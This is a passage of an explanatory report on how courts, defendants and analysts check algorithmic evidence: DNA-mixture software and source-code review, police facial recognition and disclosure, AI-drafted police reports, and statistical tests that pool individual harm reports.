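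| Effect of switching the function on | Real contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Result moved to a different verbal category, such as "moderate" to "strong" | 36 (2.9%) | 115 (0.4%) |
| The same, among ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 | 17.5% | 39.1% |
| Correct result became wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong result became correct | 1 | 5 |

The overall effect was small because most ratios were so high or so low that losing a locus made no practical difference. But when the evidence was weaker, the function often changed how strong that evidence sounded.

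FST often discarded information that would have helped the defence, as Matthews and colleagues stress, but their published counts suggest that it discarded information helpful to the prosecution at least as often. Among the non-contributors, about 70 of the changes in category favoured the innocent person and about 40 went against them. FST falsely linked 23 of them to a mixture with the data-discarding function on and 23 with it off. These figures don't fit well with the claim, quoted in The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*, that the review found a flaw which tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

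The laboratory could have missed the problem even if it had repeated its validation study after changing the code. The overall rate of false links might have looked the same as before, even though some of the people falsely linked were different. To see the effect, the laboratory would have had to compare the old and new versions result by result. An innocent person whom only the new version linked to a crime could not have known that the old version would have excluded him.

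### Who found the faults in STRmix

New York replaced FST with STRmix, a program that government scientists in New Zealand and Australia developed and many US laboratories use. Critics often cite STRmix as further proof that code reviews find errors. In *State v. Pickett*, two computer scientists told the New Jersey appeals court that STRmix had at least 13 coding faults, one of which had affected 60 criminal cases in Queensland. They said 24 of those cases needed new likelihood ratios. The court wrote that analysts had discovered errors after STRmix "was forced to reveal its source code".

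The developers dispute this. In their published reply, STRmix (2021), they count 14 faults in released versions and say that no code review found any of them.

| How the fault came to light | Found by users | Found by the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone noticed an unusual result | 2 | 1 |
| Someone recalculated the program's intermediate steps | 3 | 8 |

According to the reply, laboratory analysts noticed the Queensland fault while using the program. The laboratory corrected 24 statements before the cases reached court, and the changes were minor. Some reported ratios stayed the same because Australian laboratories report none above 100 billion. Outside experts had inspected the code three times by then and missed faults in it.

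The developers have an interest in this version, but it is much more detailed than the critics', which relied on a newspaper article. Evidence in a later murder case, *State v. Caneiro*, also supports it. The trial judge's *Findings and Conclusions of the Court* (Lemieux, 2025) describes how a California government scientist found three of the faults by redoing every calculation for individual samples in Excel. He could do this without access to the program's code because STRmix prints each step.

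In *Caneiro* the defence had the code of two versions of STRmix and found no bugs, but neither of its reviewers searched thoroughly. One reviewer, Adams, had three days and could not get a working copy of the program. The judge, Lemieux, criticised him for not seeking more help from the developers, although what Adams had asked for was in dispute. The other reviewer, Paul Martin, "surfed" the code to judge its general quality and thought it was good. The defence had not hired him to look for bugs. Lemieux accepted that finding no bugs in a code review does not prove a program reliable, but he admitted the STRmix results because the program had been tested extensively.

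Earlier reviewers of STRmix agreed to keep the code confidential, so it is hard to know what they found. Adams testified in a Washington State case that the code had taught him important things he could not have learned any other way, but he was not free to say what they were. Lemieux noted that in *Caneiro*, Adams again hinted at flaws but could not demonstrate any.

Some challenges succeed without access to the source code. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), STRmix had produced a likelihood ratio of 540 million for DNA on a gun, after an analyst assumed that five people had contributed to the sample. *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that a defence expert showed good reasons to think there were six or more contributors. Nobody had validated STRmix for that many people, and the judge excluded the result.

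The defence in *Caneiro* also ran the program, and exposed a weakness in the laboratory's procedure that a review of the code could not have found. During cross-examination, a defence lawyer used STRmix to compare one sample with a person whom the laboratory had excluded from it, and got a ratio of 9,730 in favour of that person's presence. The analyst was alarmed at first, but then explained that the laboratory had since changed its rules and would no longer exclude someone on that basis.

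### The vendors' case against opening the code

*Declaration of Mark W. Perlin* makes the fullest argument for relying on validation instead of code review. Perlin founded Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele, another DNA-mixture program. He argues mainly that a court needs to know whether a program gives the right answers, and that the way to find out is to test it on mixtures whose contributors are known. This tests the whole program at once and can expose errors that someone reading the code would not recognise.

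TrueAllele and STRmix have been tested extensively. The *Anderson* court counted 42 validation studies of TrueAllele, eight of them peer-reviewed. One study, by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory, found that TrueAllele falsely linked people to mixtures 0.005 per cent of the time, and that false links became rarer as the likelihood ratio rose. Lemieux describes a STRmix study that combined 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and tested about 20 million false contributors.

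Perlin also argues that reading the code would be slow and risky. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, which would take a reviewer eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. A court cannot make a reviewer forget a trade secret, and people sometimes break confidentiality orders. The history of STRmix supports Perlin's view that code review adds little, as does a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics. The commission advised that examining source code is not a useful way to establish facts in court, but thought vendors should provide the code, with safeguards, if a court asks.

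Defendants benefit from these programs too. Lydell Grant had spent nearly a decade in a Texas prison for murder when TrueAllele excluded him as a source of DNA from the victim's fingernails. A search of the FBI's database then identified another man, who confessed.

This is a good argument against treating code review as a substitute for testing, but FST shows why testing may not be enough. The laboratory had validated FST before it added the hidden function, and no full validation study covered the changed version. The eight-and-a-half-year estimate also assumes that someone reads every line. The function Adams found was short, and a reviewer can start with the parts of a program that discard or alter evidence.

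### What happened when courts ordered access

Some vendors allow limited access to their software. STRmix's developers offer their code to defence experts who sign a confidentiality agreement. Cybergenetics lets defendants run TrueAllele on their own data but has strongly resisted disclosing the code. In *People v. Chubbs*, a Los Angeles trial judge granted access to the code in January 2015, and an appeals court reversed the order.

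In *Pickett*, by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code under a protective order in February 2021. TrueAllele had linked Corey Pickett to a murder and other crimes, and the trial judge had refused to let him see the code before his lawyers cross-examined the expert from Perlin's side. Fasciale, the appeals judge, described the case as the first of its kind in New Jersey. A federal judge in Pennsylvania soon ordered the same for Lafon Ellis, after the company had refused to disclose the code but proposed terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Memorandum Order* (2021).

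The Markup reports that the company at first expected the defence experts to read the code on a locked iPad and take notes with pen and paper. The defence lawyers in both cases later won an electronic copy that their experts could run.

Such orders are rare. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Source Code* lists 24 cases, though it omits *Ellis*. It shows only two orders for access that no later court reversed, in *Pickett* and in *Watson*, a Virginia case. A Georgia judge refused access as recently as February 2026.

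None of these orders appears to have led to a public report on what the experts found. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, Perlin writes that defence experts inspected the code for a week in one case. The *Anderson* court noted that the defence had help from experts who had seen the code elsewhere, but relied on an industry average of six errors per thousand lines. That average would imply about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele, but it doesn't show whether any of them affects a likelihood ratio. The judges dismissed the argument as speculation. The experts may have found nothing important, or confidentiality may have kept them from saying what they found.

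The court decided that Anderson did not need TrueAllele's code. His lawyers had received a description of the algorithm, a list of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on. TrueAllele had given a ratio of 11.5 trillion for DNA on a gun. Cybergenetics had put the same data through five other programs, and the court said each gave a similar ratio.

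All five programs linked Anderson to the gun, but the ratios Perlin published varied widely. Two were about 2,000, one was 111 million, and the other two were 2.56 trillion and 17.2 trillion. Perlin describes the programs that gave the two highest ratios as the most powerful, and a program that uses more of the data can reasonably give a higher ratio for a real contributor. The rerun is therefore fairly good evidence that the DNA pointed towards Anderson, but weaker evidence that a jury should hear the number 11.5 trillion. The company also ran the comparison itself, so it wasn't independent.

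### A breath tester and a location tool

*State v. Chun* (2008), a breath-test case, produced a much clearer public result. The New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest, a device police used to test drivers for alcohol. One outside firm examined its source code for the defendants and another for the manufacturer. The defendants' experts criticised the code heavily, but the court found the device reliable enough to use, subject to conditions.

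The review found one error, which could make the device report the wrong final result when officers took a third breath sample. Most tests needed only two samples, so ordinary accuracy checks could easily have missed it. The court required a correction and published its reasons, so people in other cases could learn which tests the error might have affected.

Defence experts have had far less to examine with Cybercheck. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, says the tool can use publicly available online data to place a person's devices at a location and time. Prosecutors have relied on it in murder cases. When defence lawyers in Ohio challenged it, the company's founder testified that the company did not keep the data behind its reports, and prosecutors dropped the evidence in some cases. Without the original data, an outside expert cannot rerun a search or check where a result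 came from, so Cybercheck's accuracy in those cases may never be known. The defendants could still benefit, because the prosecution has to show that its evidence is reliable.

### Proposed Rule 707

Prosecutors usually present the results of DNA software through an expert, so Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, already requires them to show that the software is reliable. Their burden is less clear when the witness only ran the software and printed the result. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to such evidence.

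The proposed rule is not in force. The responsible committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later the committee decided not to move it forward for now. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. The revised version covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

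LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for autumn 2026, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that, as of May, any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

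The revised draft would also require whoever offers the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice. A defendant would then know that AI had produced the evidence and have time to find an expert, but the rule would give him no right to the code. It would also not apply when police use software only to find a suspect, as they often do with facial recognition, and the prosecution never offers the result as evidence.

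## Undisclosed facial recognition and AI-drafted police reports

Police often use facial recognition to pick a suspect and then build the case on other evidence, such as a witness choosing the suspect's photo. The prosecutor never offers the search as evidence, so the defendant may not learn of it. Some officers also let a language model write the first draft of their reports, and the finished report can look as if they had written it themselves.

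In both cases the defendant may not even be told that an AI contributed. An innocent defendant can suspect a mistake without being told, since he knows he was somewhere else, but he may not know what caused it. If he thinks a witness simply picked the wrong man, his lawyer will question her memory, and nobody will examine the facial recognition search that put his photo in front of her.

### How a witness can hide the search

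A face search starts with a "probe image", usually a still from a security camera, which an analyst may brighten or otherwise edit. The software turns the face into a set of measurements, compares them with photos in a database, such as mugshots or driving licence photos, and scores each photo for similarity. It returns the highest-scoring photos in order, and a person chooses one as an investigative lead.

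The list of candidates that a facial recognition search returns may not include the culprit. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the biometrics expert Michael King explains that these systems find similarities, not matches, and that police may set a low threshold so that the list is always full.

Detectives then often show a witness the chosen photo among several "fillers", photos of people who are not suspects. If the software picked an innocent man, it did so because he resembles the culprit. He may resemble the culprit more than the fillers do, so the witness can honestly choose him. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. Police can truthfully report that a witness identified the suspect without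 mentioning why his photo was included.

### How often police told defendants

The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) is the best attempt so far to measure how often police use facial recognition without disclosing it. Reporters asked more than 100 police departments for records, and 30 supplied reports and warrants from over 1,000 investigations across four years. The reporters compared these with court records and contacted defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached had not known about the facial recognition search.

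Officers often described the searches in vague terms. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, wrote that they had learned a suspect's name "by utilization of investigative databases". In Coral Springs, Florida, the department added a message to each search result telling officers not to document the lead.

Miami's records were the most detailed. Its police made 2,500 searches over four years, and the investigations that used them produced at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. About one in 16 of the people arrested, or roughly 12, learned that police had used the technology. The true share may be higher, because the reporters could not reach everyone. Police also used some searches for other purposes, such as finding the social media account of someone the victim had already named.

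Departments that defended not disclosing their searches told the *Post* that a search only provides a lead, and that reports do not usually list every database a detective consults. This would be reasonable if detectives then found independent evidence, but a witness's choice of a lookalike from a line-up is not independent of the search that found the lookalike.

### How three people learned of the search

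In 2022 Georgia police arrested Quran Reid on a Louisiana warrant for using stolen credit cards. He said he had never been to Louisiana. The detective had sworn that a "credible source" had pointed to Reid. According to the *Post*, Reid had been in jail for days when his lawyer told him that the source was facial recognition software. The lawyer pointed out that Reid has a mole that the man in the crime-scene image lacks, and the case ended. The mole could have cleared him without any disclosure about AI, but the disclosure showed that the detective had presented a computer's suggestion to a judge as if it came from a reliable informant.

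Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, where she had never been. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. The bank investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search or how. He told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. The ACLU (2026) blames both the incorrect result and the lack of adequate follow-up in its letter to the first county's police chief.

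A law that makes police disclose their searches might not have helped in those two counties, because the officers may not have known that anyone had run a search. Private searches have led to other arrests too. Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, reports that police in Reno arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face.

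Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over stolen watches, and he learned from a detective's chance remark that facial recognition was involved. As Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that year, Williams held the security-camera picture next to his face during questioning, and a detective said that the computer must have got it wrong. Williams sued, and in the 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that officers would no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. The city also agreed to review warrants based on face searches going back to 2017. The remark therefore led to a change in procedure, which quietly dropping his charges would not have done.

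### At least 16 known wrongful arrests

In 2024 the *Post* knew of seven wrongful arrests, and by April 2026 Yu and Wessler had listed 14. At least two more have since become public. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) reports that a North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail over a crime in Jacksonville, Florida. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a Jacksonville case that may be the same one. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a Kentucky detective who arrested him for cheque fraud in 2024.

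The count depends on who found out and who went public, so its growth doesn't show that the error rate rose. Police may be running more searches, or lawyers may be asking about them more often.

The known cases are also unusually easy to disprove. Kimberlee Williams and Reid lived far from the crimes. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Angela Lipps, who also lived far away, spent six months in jail in a North Dakota case. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police wanted. An innocent man who lives near the shop, has the right build and spent the evening alone would find it much harder to clear himself. If he pleads guilty without learning of the facial recognition search, his case will be counted as a success for the technology. Nobody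 can count undiscovered errors, so 16 is a minimum and cannot be turned into an error rate.

### What a good test score leaves out

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests face recognition programs on large sets of photos. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) reported that when the best programs searched good-quality photos of 12 million people, they failed to rank the right person first in about one of every 1,000 searches. By 2025 the vendor NEC was reporting an error rate of 0.07 per cent in a NIST test of the same size.

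Security-camera stills are much harder to match than mugshots. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in 2020 that one leading program's error rate in NIST testing rose from 0.1 per cent on mugshots to 9.3 per cent on photos taken "in the wild". Grother told the *Post* that top programs are more likely to misidentify people of colour, women and the elderly.

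Even a perfect score on such photos would not account for errors that occur when the culprit isn't in the database. The miss rate covers only searches for people who are in it, and the police don't know whether their culprit is. Suppose they run 1,000 searches, the culprit's photo is in the database for 600 of them, and the program ranks him first in 99 per cent of those. That gives 594 correct leads. In the other 400 searches there is no correct answer, but a program set to fill its list will still rank someone first. Including the 6 misses, 406 of the 1,000 searches would put an innocent person at the top.

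NIST also measures how often programs return strangers when the right person is absent, but that rate depends on the threshold, which police can lower or remove. King says that police often relax the controls that support accuracy. A laboratory test also doesn't cover what officers do with the list. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer in Jacksonville Beach treated a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification of Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. To measure errors in police use, someone would have to follow a representative set of real searches through to the arrests and establish independently who committed each crime.

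### Arteaga's right to details he never received

In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, the defence already knew about the facial recognition search and wanted to examine it. A gunman had robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, in 2019. State analysts searched with a still from the shop's camera, found no match and asked for a better image. Detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective picked a new still and reported Arteaga as a "possible match". Two of the shop's employees then chose his photo.

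His lawyers asked for 13 items, including the program's name, source code and error rates, every edited copy of the probe image, the ranked candidates and the analyst's training. Prosecutors supplied the New York search report, with the first ten candidates and their scores. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the arrest was based on the witnesses, not the software.

The appeals court reversed that decision in June 2023. It reasoned that a line-up built around a mistaken match leaves out the real culprit, who might be among the other candidates. It still let prosecutors use the witnesses' identifications.

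Arteaga never got the details. *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (New Jersey Monitor, 2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not provide them, largely because police in another state, New York, had made the match. Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. He maintains his innocence, and no one outside the New York police has been able to check the match.

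The ruling may have helped other people. Arteaga recalls that a stranger in a courthouse cell hugged him and said he was going home because of the case. But Tamar Lerer of New Jersey's public defender's office said a year later that defence lawyers were still not receiving the material, and that prosecutors told them to subpoena it themselves.

In June 2026 the state's Supreme Court narrowed the right and clarified what it covers. Tybear Miles, who was charged with murder, had asked for the same 13 items. The court rejected a fixed checklist, but ordered prosecutors to disclose the software's name, version and known error rates, to identify the database and the operator, and to show how police had used the software and database. It wrote that this information will be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. Miles can get the source code only if he shows a particular need for it, and his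 lawyer conceded that he didn't yet know whether it would help.

The limited material that prosecutors had handed over showed that one search had ranked Miles eighth out of ten and that another had put five photos of him at the top. The state police had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear where the results came from. Even with so little material, the defence could ask about the candidates ranked above Miles without reading any code.

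Prosecutors argued that an informant's tip would have led police to Miles anyway. The state's attorney general accepted that police should disclose how they used a search, but opposed disclosing the software's "inner workings" without a strong need. This position is fairly sensible for finding faults in police procedure, since the known wrongful arrests mostly involve officers who trusted a weak lead. However, it would make faults in the software itself harder to find.

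### Disclosure rules, but no count of corrections

Washington State and Colorado require agencies to tell defendants before trial that they used facial recognition. Since October 2024, Maryland has required disclosure of the system, the databases and the results, and it bars police from arresting someone based on a match alone. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has adopted a restriction on warrants similar to Detroit's. After the *Post* shared its findings, Miami's police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure.

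None of these places appears to have published a count of the challenges that followed or of the mistaken identifications that came to light. Police in Arvada, Colorado, gave the *Post* documents showing that they had disclosed every use since the state's law passed, which is evidence that they complied but does not show whether disclosure uncovered any errors. Miami's prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 earlier cases. Even a count of dropped charges could overstate the number of errors, because a prosecutor may drop a sound case to avoid a dispute over the software.

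Telling the judge who issues the warrant that police used facial recognition could prevent a wrongful arrest, but telling the defendant comes too late for that. In Osorio's case, Judge Meredith found "good reason" to think that a judge would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified his suspect. The November 2026 ruling lets the lawsuit continue without deciding who wins. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports the dismissal of a lawsuit by Woodruff, whose lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

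### From body-camera audio to a police report

Police reports influence whether prosecutors bring charges and what officers later remember in court. In April 2024 Axon, the largest US maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One, which writes a first draft of the report from the camera's audio. Software transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, leaving marked gaps for details the officer must add. The officer edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and submits it.

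Mistakes can enter at each step. The transcript may contain a wrong word or credit a word to the wrong speaker, and the audio doesn't capture a nod or a raised fist. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, the television station Fox 13 reported. The police caught the error because it was absurd. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the draft might have attributed an actor's threat to the suspect, and a tired officer could have signed it.

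In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI. It mentioned a less obvious mistake, in which a report named an officer who had not been at the scene. These are single examples, and nobody has published a reliable error rate for reports that officers have signed.

Once the officer has edited the draft, a reader cannot tell which sentences came from the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the model's original draft. It quoted an Axon product manager who said this was by design because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. If an officer's testimony later contradicts the report, he can blame the software, and the defence has no original draft to check his claim against.

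Two states now require disclosure.

| Requirement | Utah, SB 180 (since May 2025) | California, SB 524 (since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The report discloses that AI helped write it | Yes | Yes, and names the program |
| The officer confirms having checked it | Yes | Yes |
| The agency keeps the first draft | No | Yes, for as long as it keeps the report |
| The agency records who used the AI and which footage it drew on | No | Yes |

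Utah's notice gives a defence lawyer a reason to watch the recording. California's law also lets her compare the recording with the draft, and the draft with the signed report, if she obtains them. She can then see whether the software or the officer introduced an error, and whether the officer missed one the software made. An agency could make the same comparisons for a random sample of reports, including those from cases where the defendant pleaded guilty and never complained. No California agency appears to have published such a comparison.

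Axon argues that the tool frees officers from paperwork and that they remain responsible for every word. Departments can require a minimum amount of editing, or have the software insert obvious errors that an officer must remove before submitting the report. The company also cites a blind comparison in which its drafts matched or outperformed officers' own reports on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, though a report can do well on all five and still attribute a statement to the wrong person.

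The evidence that AI report-drafting software saves time is weaker than its sellers claim. In a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, officers using the software did not finish their reports any faster (Adams and colleagues, *No Man's Hand*, 2024).

An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press in 2024 that his AI draft was better than anything he could have written. It included the colour of a car, which another officer had mentioned and he did not remember hearing. Axon's supporters see this as a more complete report. Jay Stanley of the ACLU objects that officers should record what they remember before they read the AI draft, because reading it may alter their memory. The sergeant's report would contain a fact he could not vouch for from memory, and without a notice that AI was used or a saved draft, a lawyer questioning him would have no reason to ask where it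 came from.

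## How separate reports become evidence about a system

A lawyer who finds an invented statement in an AI-drafted police report can have the report corrected, but she can't tell from that one report whether the software often makes the same mistake. Even a sound system makes some wrong decisions, so one reversed decision rarely proves a defect.

Suppose clerks at the Denver nurse's screening company attach a stranger's eviction to one file in 1,000 by mistyping a case number, and the loose matching rule does the same to one file in 2,000. If the nurse knows only that her file contains a false eviction, a clerk's mistake is twice as likely to be the cause as the rule. But if she met nine other people with false evictions, and all ten had very common surnames, the rule would be a much better explanation, because clerks mistype case numbers regardless of the applicant's surname.

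People often can't tell a fault from bad luck until they compare cases. The Horizon helpline, for example, could tell each sub-postmaster that nobody else had the problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people looking for harmful behaviour by algorithms were unsure whether what they had seen counted as harm, especially when they didn't know what had happened to others. The paper also describes FairFare, a tool that pools rideshare drivers' pay data. Drivers already suspected they were underpaid, and the pooled figures helped them organise and influenced legislation.

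### Comparing shares of reports

In their 2025 paper on pooled reports, Dai and colleagues propose a way to make such comparisons while reports are still arriving. The analyst compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all the people the system affects. A group can be any category recorded in the data, such as women over 65 or people with common surnames.

Suppose people with common surnames make up 20 per cent of the applicants the company screens but send 35 per cent of the reports. They are over-represented in the reports by a factor of 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. The analyst chooses a threshold, β, and tests whether the long-run factor exceeds it.

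The first few reports may be lopsided by chance. An ordinary significance test allows for this if the analyst runs it once, but if she reruns it after every report, she will eventually get a "significant" result by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often she looks.

In one of these tests, the analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the next report will come from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of applicants. With β = 1.75, the break-even share in the surname example is 35 per cent. If she bets 17.5 per cent of her money, a report from the group multiplies her total by 1.325 and any other report multiplies it by 0.825. At a 35 per cent share she can expect to break even, since 0.35 × 1.325 + 0.65 × 0.825 = 1.

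Suppose an analyst starts with $1 and bets that a group's share of reports is above a baseline. If the share is no higher than the baseline, the chance that her $1 ever grows to $290 is at most one in 290. If she watches 29 groups and raises an alarm only when the bet on one of them reaches $290, her chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. If half of all reports came from people with common surnames, she would typically need about 130 reports to raise an alarm. The actual test adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

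### From extra reports to extra harm

An alarm establishes only that a group sends more than its share of reports. The company may wrong its members more often, or they may complain more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ:

ρ = share of people who report ÷ share of people harmed

If 100 of 10,000 applicants report and the company wrongly refused 500, ρ is 100/500, or 0.2. This differs from the reporting rate because ρ counts every report, including those from people the company treated correctly.

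A group's over-representation equals its members' chance of reporting divided by everyone's chance of reporting. In the surname example, if 35 of the 2,000 people with common surnames report, their chance is 1.75 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for all 10,000 applicants. Since the chance of reporting is ρ times the chance of harm,

over-representation = (ρ for the group × group's chance of harm) ÷ (ρ for everyone × everyone's chance of harm)

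= (ρ for the group ÷ ρ for everyone) × relative risk

Relative risk is the group's chance of harm divided by the average chance. If the over-representation is at least β, and the group's ρ is at most *b* times the average, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In Dai and colleagues' example, no group's ρ is more than 1.25 times the average, and the test finds a group over-represented by a factor of at least 1.75. That group's relative risk is therefore at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, which means the system harms the group's members at least 40 per cent more often than average.

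The analyst has to assume a value for *b* or estimate it from other data, because the reports alone aren't enough to determine it. The test will also miss a fault that harms every group equally, however serious, because no group will be over-represented.

### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first replayed real reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two US health agencies. They took the 2021 reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. The alarm for men aged 18 to 29 came after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April, depending on the version of the test and on β, which they set between 2 and 3. The alarm for boys aged 12 to 17 came after 241 to 612 reports, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for the youngest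 of them until May.

This was an easier problem than finding wrong refusals. Doctors had already published cases of myocarditis, so the researchers knew which side effect to look for. A doctor can also diagnose myocarditis, while a rejected applicant often doesn't know whether the decision was wrong. The order of the reports also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them and set β at 2, after 100 reports the strictest version had raised an alarm in only about 20 of 100 runs.

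No database of mortgage reports existed, so they simulated one from the records of about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table shows the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm, under three assumptions about who reports.

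| β | Healthier finances, more likely to report | Everyone refused reports | Healthier finances, less likely to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |
| *Highest group ρ ÷ average ρ* | *1.4* | *2.3* | *2.7* |

Across all three versions of the test, the average number of reports needed to raise an alarm ranged from 60 to nearly 30,000. In one setting, the strictest version never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports. There might not be that many real complaints. In the 1992 study of refused borrowers, 2 per cent disputed their credit reports. If lenders had refused all 183,000 applicants and the same share had complained, there would have been about 3,700 complaints.

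The betting test mostly flagged the right groups. Those it flagged first had, on average, 65 to 98 per cent more harm than the population as a whole. But the bottom row shows that an analyst could easily assume too low a value for *b*. A limit of 1.25 would have been too low for at least one group in each of the three simulations. With *b* at 2.3, an over-representation of 1.75 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.76, which is not evidence of extra harm.

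The simulation also made the chance of reporting depend only on an applicant's finances, leaving out differences in trust, language and access to notices. Some of the refusals it counted as harm may have been correct for other reasons, such as a poor payment history.

### How a notice can cause a false warning

If a notice raised everyone's reporting by the same proportion, *b* would not change and the necessary reports would arrive sooner. But if it reaches or persuades one group more than others, it can cause an alarm even when there is no extra harm.

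Suppose the screening company wrongly refuses 5 per cent of 10,000 applicants. A fifth of the applicants are under 30, and they are wrongly refused no more often than the rest. The company then starts telling people that an AI contributed, but only in its phone app, which mostly younger applicants use.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 400 |
| Reports before the notice | 10 | 40 |
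| Reports after the notice | 25 | 40 |

The younger group's share of reports rises from 20 to 38 per cent, an over-representation of 1.9. If reports kept arriving in these proportions, a test with β = 1.75 would eventually raise an alarm. Younger applicants' relative risk is 1 and *b* has risen to 1.9, but an analyst who still assumed that *b* was 1.25 would conclude that the company harms them at least 40 per cent more often.

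The wording of a notice could have a similar effect even if everyone received it, because the AI label in RAND's hiring story alarmed white readers more than others. Unequal reporting can also hide harm if the people affected complain less often, as Raval found in neighbourhoods with more Black residents.

Publicity can also change who reports. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, notes in its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) that complaints about bank accounts spiked in early 2025 after it announced several enforcement cases. Some of the new complainants had probably just recognised a real problem, but the spike doesn't mean banks had started making more mistakes.

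### What data would repair the comparison

The analyst first needs to know who could have reported. Analysts of VAERS reports can use government counts of vaccinated people, although Dai and colleagues had to estimate the number in each combination of age and sex. US lenders must publish data on mortgage applicants. For tenant screening, probably only the company and its customers know how many people in each group applied.

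If the company also recorded who received the AI notice, the analyst could compare reports only among those people. That would account for the notice reaching only some applicants, but not for it persuading some recipients more than others to report. To measure persuasion, the company could send different versions of the notice to randomly chosen applicants and count the reports from each group.

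A random audit would be the most direct check. If auditors reviewed 500 applications from younger people and 500 from older people and found the same rate of wrong refusals, the warning would probably be false. Auditing all 115 groups in the mortgage data at 500 applications per group would take 57,500 reviews. Auditors can use reports to choose which few groups to check first, even when *b* is too uncertain to support a conclusion about harm.

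The analyst also has to know which system each report concerns. If the notice named the software and its version, she could pool reports from applicants refused by different landlords. Dai and colleagues' 2026 paper also calls for every report to be tied to a specific system, but notes that such public reporting schemes are not yet mainstream for AI.

### Vaccine reports and consumer complaints

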